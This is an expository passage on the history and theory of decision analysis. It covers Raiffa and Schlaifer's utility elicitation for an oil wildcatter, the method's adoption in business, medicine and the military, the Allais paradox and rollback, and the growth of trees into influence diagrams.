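If losing $100,000 has a utility of 0 and gaining $300,000 has a utility of 1, the first statement implies that staying where he is has a utility of 0.5. The second implies that a gain of $100,000 has a utility of 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1. The third implies that a loss of $60,000 has a utility of 0.25, halfway between 0 and 0.5.

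He explains some of these answers by the total he would have left, such as the $40,000 he could start again with after paying for the insurance. Raiffa and Schlaifer had found that people answered differently when asked about gains and losses than when asked about their total assets. They decided to ask about total assets because questions about gains and losses tended to produce what Raiffa called "zero illusions".

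The tree needs utilities for amounts that the wildcatter has not mentioned. The simplest way to get them is to join his five points with straight lines. A smoother curve through the same points would give slightly different values, such as these:

| Change in wealth | Straight lines | A smoother curve |
|---|---|---|
| −$80,000 (test, then dry hole) | 0.125 | 0.140 |
| −$10,000 (test, no drilling) | 0.458 | 0.465 |
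| $40,000 (test, then wet hole) | 0.600 | 0.615 |
| $190,000 (test, then soaking hole) | 0.863 | 0.885 |

Rollback works as before, with utilities in place of dollars:

| Plan | Straight lines | A smoother curve |
|---|---|---|
| Walk away | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Drill at once | 0.456 | 0.470 |
| Test, drill only on a closed structure | 0.495 | 0.504 |
| Test, drill on an open or closed structure | 0.494 | 0.507 |

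Both curves are consistent with everything he said, but they lead to different decisions. With straight lines, he should walk away, because he would pay at most about $8,650 for the test, which is less than the fee. Someone who goes by expected money would pay up to $12,500. With the smoother curve, he should test and follow the same plan as before.

The straight lines are the less plausible of the two. They imply that he would be indifferent to some fair gambles once he had won, say, $50,000, which fits poorly with his statement that he doesn't want to take part in fair gambles. If he is averse to risk at every level of wealth, his curve bends downwards throughout, so it lies above the straight lines between the known points. Replacing the lines with such a curve can only raise the score for testing, while the score for walking away stays at 0.5. Drilling at once still scores below 0.5 on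 every such curve through his five points.

The choice between testing and walking away is too close for three answers to settle. With straight lines, the best testing plan is about as good to him as losing $1,240 for certain, and with the smoother curve it is about as good as gaining $2,000. An analyst should ask him another question or two before advising him. The first should be about small losses, because he has a 41 percent chance of paying for the test and then not drilling. For example, the analyst could ask how much he would pay to insure against an even chance of losing $60,000. The straight lines imply $30,000, and a higher answer would favour the test.

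He might also keep only part of the venture, as members of Grayson's syndicates did. In his lecture notes, Raiffa describes a Mr. Chelsea, who would give up $17,000 to avoid a drilling venture with an average gain of $13,000, and asks what Chelsea should do if he could take any fraction of it. If the wildcatter in the Harvard case finds a partner to bear half of every cost and take half of every return, then even with straight lines, testing and then drilling on an open or closed structure has an expected utility of about 0.511 for him, so he should go ahead. The partner would gain just as much if he had the same wealth and attitude to risk, so two people who should each refuse the whole venture can sensibly share it.

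## How the method fared in classrooms, practice and theory

In the mid-1960s, Schlaifer made decisions under uncertainty a required subject for all 800 students entering the Business School's MBA programme each year. He taught it through cases in his first-year course, Managerial Economics. Some of the less numerate students disliked it, and at the end of one semester students burned one of his books. Raiffa, who thought the book deserved a prize, told Fienberg the course had shown that future managers could learn the method. He also thought Schlaifer had introduced it too quickly and hadn't taken enough care to make it palatable.

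The method spread further through teaching and magazines. In 1960–61, at the Ford Foundation's request, Raiffa ran an 11-month mathematics programme for 40 management professors and taught them statistics from the subjective point of view. Some later became deans of leading business schools. Magee's 1964 article in the *Harvard Business Review* gave managers an example they could follow with little mathematics, in which a chemical company had to choose between a large plant and a small one that it could expand later.

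Raiffa helped to design Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, whose early curriculum included decision analysis and a Bayesian course in statistics. The Bayesian course disappeared after new teachers arrived and taught what they had learned as students. Textbooks kept decision trees but often left out most of the rest of decision analysis. *Can't See the Forest Because of the Decision Trees* (1998) criticises introductory management science texts for concentrating on the calculations and ignoring the barriers to using them.

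### Companies that tried it

Rex Brown's *Do Managers Find Decision Theory Useful?* (*Harvard Business Review*, 1970) surveyed firms that were using decision analysis or had tried it. Some had several years' experience, others had only begun, one or two were disappointed, and two were consultants in the field. According to Giauque's summary in *Organizational Decision Making* (1975), Brown found that the method changed firms' general procedures little but often greatly improved individual decisions. It worked best when an analyst worked closely with one executive and reported to him. The main obstacles were managers' lack of training, poor communication with analysts, and the difficulty of finding out who was responsible for a decision.

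Brown surveyed firms interested in the method, so his survey could not show how common it was. In the summer of 1971, Longbottom and Wade looked for applications in British firms (*An investigation into the application of decision analysis in United Kingdom companies*, 1973). They found a number of successful studies, mainly in capital investment and marketing, but concluded that difficulty in assessing subjective probabilities and attitudes to risk severely restricted the method's use.

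In one of the successes that Giauque describes, a manufacturer had two compounds for the same market and had to decide whether to finish developing one, both or neither. The analysis showed that one compound was clearly better, but that even this one looked unprofitable. That result depended heavily on the assumed size of the international market, so the company studied the market further before deciding.

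Giauque also explains why many organisations might not want such clarity. Drawing on Richard Cyert and James March's research on large firms, he argues that departments with conflicting aims often stay on good terms by keeping their shared goals vague. Managers also rely on standard procedures to avoid predicting uncertain events. A decision tree requires them to state both the goals and the probabilities, which can expose hidden disagreements. On this account, managers may avoid the method even when they understand it.

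Even specialists did not always want a full tree. Ulvila's *A Pilot Survey of Computer Programs for Decision Analysis* (1975) describes a consulting firm that had written a rollback program and stopped using it in 1971. Its clients got more from a chart of each option's possible returns and their probabilities. Schlaifer's own programs elicited probabilities and utilities but could not roll back a tree the user had drawn, and few people outside Harvard used them. The Stanford Research Institute, whose consultants relied on trees, had the most widely used rollback program.

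The American military was more enthusiastic. Barclay, Brown and Kelly (1977), in *Handbook for Decision Analysis*, reported a "dramatic burgeoning" of efforts by defence agencies since 1970, though they and their co-authors worked for a firm that the Defense Department paid to develop the method. Among companies, Du Pont stayed with the method. Its analysts were already using a rollback program in 1975 to plan moves into new businesses, and *Management and Application of Decision and Risk Analysis in Du Pont* (1992) credits the method with helping one business find a strategy that added $175 million in value. That figure is hard to check because nobody can know what the business would have done otherwise.

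Most firms did not adopt the method. Ronald Howard, who had named the field in print, conceded in *Decision Analysis: Practice and Promise* (1988) that decision analysis had not become commonplace "even in very important decisions". Smith and von Winterfeldt counted articles on decision analysis in the journal *Management Science* and found that their number grew until the mid-1980s and then fell somewhat. Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018), in *Decision Theory Made Relevant*, judged that decision theory was "largely absent from business decision making", except in places such as the research departments of financial institutions and some capital-intensive industries. Their judgment is an informed opinion rather than a count, but it agrees with Howard's.

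### Asking experts for probabilities

Raiffa, Schlaifer and their students found that experts, many of them design engineers and marketing specialists at Du Pont and Ford, were willing to put numbers on their judgments, though sceptics had told the two men that real experts would refuse. But Raiffa recalled that when an expert gave a range that should have had an even chance of containing the true figure, it did so only about a third of the time.

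An invented example shows how much this error can cost. An expert's figures imply that a product launch would lose $5,000 on average, with an even chance that the result will fall between a loss of about $11,700 and a gain of about $1,700. If the possible profits follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), learning the true profit in advance is worth about $1,980. But if the range has only a one-third chance of containing the true profit, the curve should be about 1.57 times as wide, and the same information is worth about $4,060. The manager should not launch on present knowledge in either case, but if she trusts the expert's range, she will spend too little on finding out more.

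Raiffa and Schlaifer warned experts to expect contradictions in their answers. They asked the same question in different ways, showed the experts where their answers conflicted, and invited them to think again. Marc Alpert and Raiffa tested whether training improved Business School students' estimates of uncertain quantities. They found that after feedback the students gave wider ranges, but the ranges were still too narrow.

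Utilities also depend on the wording of the questions. Smith and von Winterfeldt describe experiments that compared two standard methods of measuring them. In the first method, the analyst fixes a sure amount and asks what probability of winning would make a gamble equally good. In the second, the analyst fixes the probabilities and asks for the equivalent sure amount. The two methods should give the same curve, but the second generally makes people look more willing to take risks. The oil wildcatter's three statements all concerned even chances, so they belong to the second method. Under the first he might have seemed more cautious, and his choice between testing and walking away was already very close.

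Critics said it was wrong to build a logical structure on such poor inputs. Savage replied, "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." Raiffa explained that by the void Savage meant making no use of judgment at all. That is a good answer to a statistician who would exclude opinion, but less so to a manager, who will still use judgment after rejecting the method, without writing it down. The reason to write it down is that colleagues can then see which number they disagree about and whether changing it would change the decision.

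### Allais's choices drawn as a tree

Better answers from experts would not satisfy critics who rejected the rule for combining them. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that many people make in a way expected utility forbids. A common version has these prizes:

| Option | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
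| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people choose A, the certain million, over B, but choose D over C. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $5 million a utility of 1 and $1 million a utility of *u*. Choosing A over B implies that *u* > 0.10 + 0.89*u*, so *u* must be above 10/11, but choosing D over C implies that 0.10 > 0.11*u*, so *u* must be below 10/11.

Drawing each problem as a tree that starts with a chance node shows where the conflict lies. An 89 percent branch leads to a fixed prize, $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. The 11 percent branch leads to a decision between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and this decision is the same in both problems. Rollback resolves this decision without regard to the 89 percent branch, so anyone who uses rollback must choose either A and C or B and D.

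Savage himself at first chose the pair of options that the theory forbids. He changed his mind after looking at the problem another way, but he never changed it about Ellsberg's urns. He thought anyone who tentatively accepts a theory must study the cases where it seems to go wrong and decide, on reflection, whether to keep the theory or the first impression.

The principle at issue is independence, the sure-thing principle's counterpart for known probabilities. If one gamble is better than another, it should remain better when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third gamble. Irving LaValle and Kenneth Wapman argued in 1986 that folding back requires independence. Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker then showed, in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis* (1994), that independence follows from the modest requirements that people may fold back a tree and may swap the order of two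 consecutive chance nodes.

The second requirement matters because someone can work backwards without taking ordinary averages. A cautious man, for example, might value a fair coin toss by giving the better result a weight of 0.4 and the worse one 0.6. Suppose he faces two tosses with no decision between them. If the first coin lands tails, he gets $40. If it lands heads, he gets $100 if the second coin also lands heads and nothing otherwise.

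If the tree starts with the first coin, heads leads to a toss that he values at 0.4 × $100 = $40, and tails leads to $40, so the whole tree is worth $40 to him. If it starts with the second coin, heads leads to a toss between $100 and $40, which he values at $64, and tails leads to a toss between nothing and $40, which he values at $16. The same bet is then worth 0.4 × $64 + 0.6 × $16 = $35.20 to him. Ordinary averaging gives $45 in either order.

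Defenders of the choices Allais described could accept the theorem and reject rollback. The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that a person who cares about a gamble as a whole has no reason to ignore the branches that did not occur. His example is a mother with one treat and two children. She prefers tossing a coin to simply giving the treat to either child. If the losing child asks for another toss, she can sensibly refuse because the child has already had a fair chance. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice", in which a person picks the best overall plan and keeps to it even if a later choice looks unattractive at the time.

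Without that resolve, information can leave a person worse off. A woman might prefer D to C but choose the certain million if she reached the 11 percent branch. If someone tells her, before she chooses between C and D, whether that branch has occurred, she will take the million whenever it has, and so end up with option C. She would therefore pay not to know, which someone who maximises expected utility would never do.

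Machina and McClennen show that the popular Allais pair of choices need not be a mistake, but their alternative is hard to use in practice. A wildcatter who followed it might have to consider what he would have received had the soundings been bad when deciding whether to drill on a promising site. He would also have to compare whole strategies instead of settling one node at a time. Sarin and Wakker's result shows what a user of rollback has accepted, but it can't persuade someone who finds the Allais pair more convincing than the two requirements.

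### Trees that grow too large

People who accept the axioms can still find the arithmetic unmanageable. The physician in Shenoy's example must decide whether to treat patients for a disease that causes a harmful bodily condition, which in turn causes a symptom. Ten percent of patients have the disease. The condition is present in 80 percent of those with the disease and 15 percent of the others. Of patients with the condition, 70 percent show the symptom, compared with 20 percent of those without it. The utilities are:

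| Act | Condition and disease | Condition only | Disease only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The decision tree runs from symptom to treatment to condition to disease, with 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 paths, so she must first reverse the known probabilities by Bayes' theorem. For instance, the chance of the condition in a patient with the symptom is 0.1505/0.3075, or about 0.489. Rollback then gives:

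| What she sees | Probability | Treat | Do not treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 0.3075 | 5.759 | 5.603 |
| No symptom | 0.6925 | 4.417 | 8.978 |

She should treat only patients with the symptom, and the value of that plan is 0.3075 × 5.759 + 0.6925 × 8.978 = 7.988. Never treating anyone is worth 7.940, so on these figures looking for the symptom adds only 0.048.

Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of paths, so twenty variables would give more than a million. Shenoy counts 71 arithmetic steps for the small medical tree, including 30 to reverse the probabilities. The same problem takes 43 steps with what he calls a scenario tree, which uses joint probabilities. A scenario tree has as many paths as a decision tree, and it doesn't save steps when the known probabilities are already in the order the decision tree needs.

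An influence diagram is smaller than a decision tree because it has one node for each variable, with arrows for the dependencies and for what the decision maker knows when choosing. The medical problem needs four such nodes and one more for the utilities. The solver still needs Bayes' theorem but can apply it to two variables at a time by reversing one arrow, which cuts the preparation from 30 steps to 20. Once the physician knows whether the condition is present, the symptom gives her no more information about the disease, so the solver can avoid repetition and do only four separate calculations for the tree's eight disease nodes. Large influence diagrams remain hard to solve, and the 2026 work on the oil wildcatter's problem is an attempt to solve them faster.

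In *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (2007), Rogard, Gelman and Lu trace part of the difficulty to mixing averages and maximums. An average of averages is an average, and a maximum of maximums is a maximum, but a tree that alternates between the two can't be simplified this way. Estimating the branches from small samples also creates a bias. Suppose two teaching methods are equally good in a school district, and separate trials estimate the average score under each with a standard error of 5 points. The higher estimate will exceed the true score by about 2.8 points on average, because it is the one with the more favorable error. An analyst who folds back raw estimates will therefore tend to overestimate the value of the chosen option.

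### From the ward to health policy

The method suited medicine better than it suited much of business. Giauque points out that medical data are fairly easy to get and that the decisions have serious consequences. The same choice also comes up for many patients, so one analysis can serve them all. By 1975 researchers had used the method to analyse the treatment of strep throat, high blood pressure and fluid around the lungs.

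In the mid-1960s Raiffa worked with William Schwartz, a chief of medicine who wanted every doctor to take a course in decision analysis. Schwartz made his rounds with a hand calculator and half a dozen students, all but drawing a tree for each patient and working backwards. Raiffa thought this too ambitious. He wanted research specialists to analyse whole classes of illness and publish the trees in the appendices of reference books, where practising doctors could use the results. In 1970 he believed he had the stronger argument, but by 2002 he thought that small, fast computers had proved Schwartz right.

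Health economists use trees in a way closer to Raiffa's proposal, to compare the costs and benefits of treatments for whole groups of patients. They also use the value of information to judge whether another trial is worth its cost. Suppose a new drug has a 0.7 chance of being worth $800 more per patient than the old one, after costs, and a 0.3 chance of being worth $1,000 less. On average it is worth $260 more, so a health service that must choose now should adopt it. A trial that settled the question would have a 0.3 chance of preventing the $1,000 loss, an expected gain of $300 per patient. With 50,000 patients to treat afterwards, the service could justify spending up to $15 million on the trial.

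### What the 1968 book left out

In 2002 Raiffa wrote of *Decision Analysis*, "I completely missed the boat." He had been so taken with the mathematics that he neglected the earlier work of finding the problem, deciding on the objectives and thinking of options. That work matters because rollback can choose only among the options drawn in the tree.

Raiffa's own experience might have warned him about the problem of conflicting objectives. When he was deciding between Columbia and Harvard in 1957, the hard part was working out what he and his wife cared about. They listed ten objectives, weighted them and scored the two universities on each. Harvard won easily. They then told their friends and family, but not the universities, that they were going to Harvard, and waited a week to see how well they slept. Raiffa later studied conflicting objectives with his student Ralph Keeney, and they published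 a book on the subject in 1976.

In *Smart Choices* (1999), Raiffa, Keeney and John Hammond tried to make up for the earlier omission with advice for the general public on framing problems, objectives and alternatives. The book sold more than 200,000 copies, according to Keeney in *Remembering Howard Raiffa* (2016). Even so, Raiffa said in 2015 that there had been less progress than he wished in applying methods to real decisions.

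Gilboa and colleagues see the same gap in business strategy, where the possible acts may be endless and inventing a good one is much of the task. They would keep the theory but use it to calculate an answer only when the options and probabilities are clear. Otherwise, an analyst can still use it to question a manager's reasoning, for instance by asking whether she thinks an outcome is likely only because she wants it.
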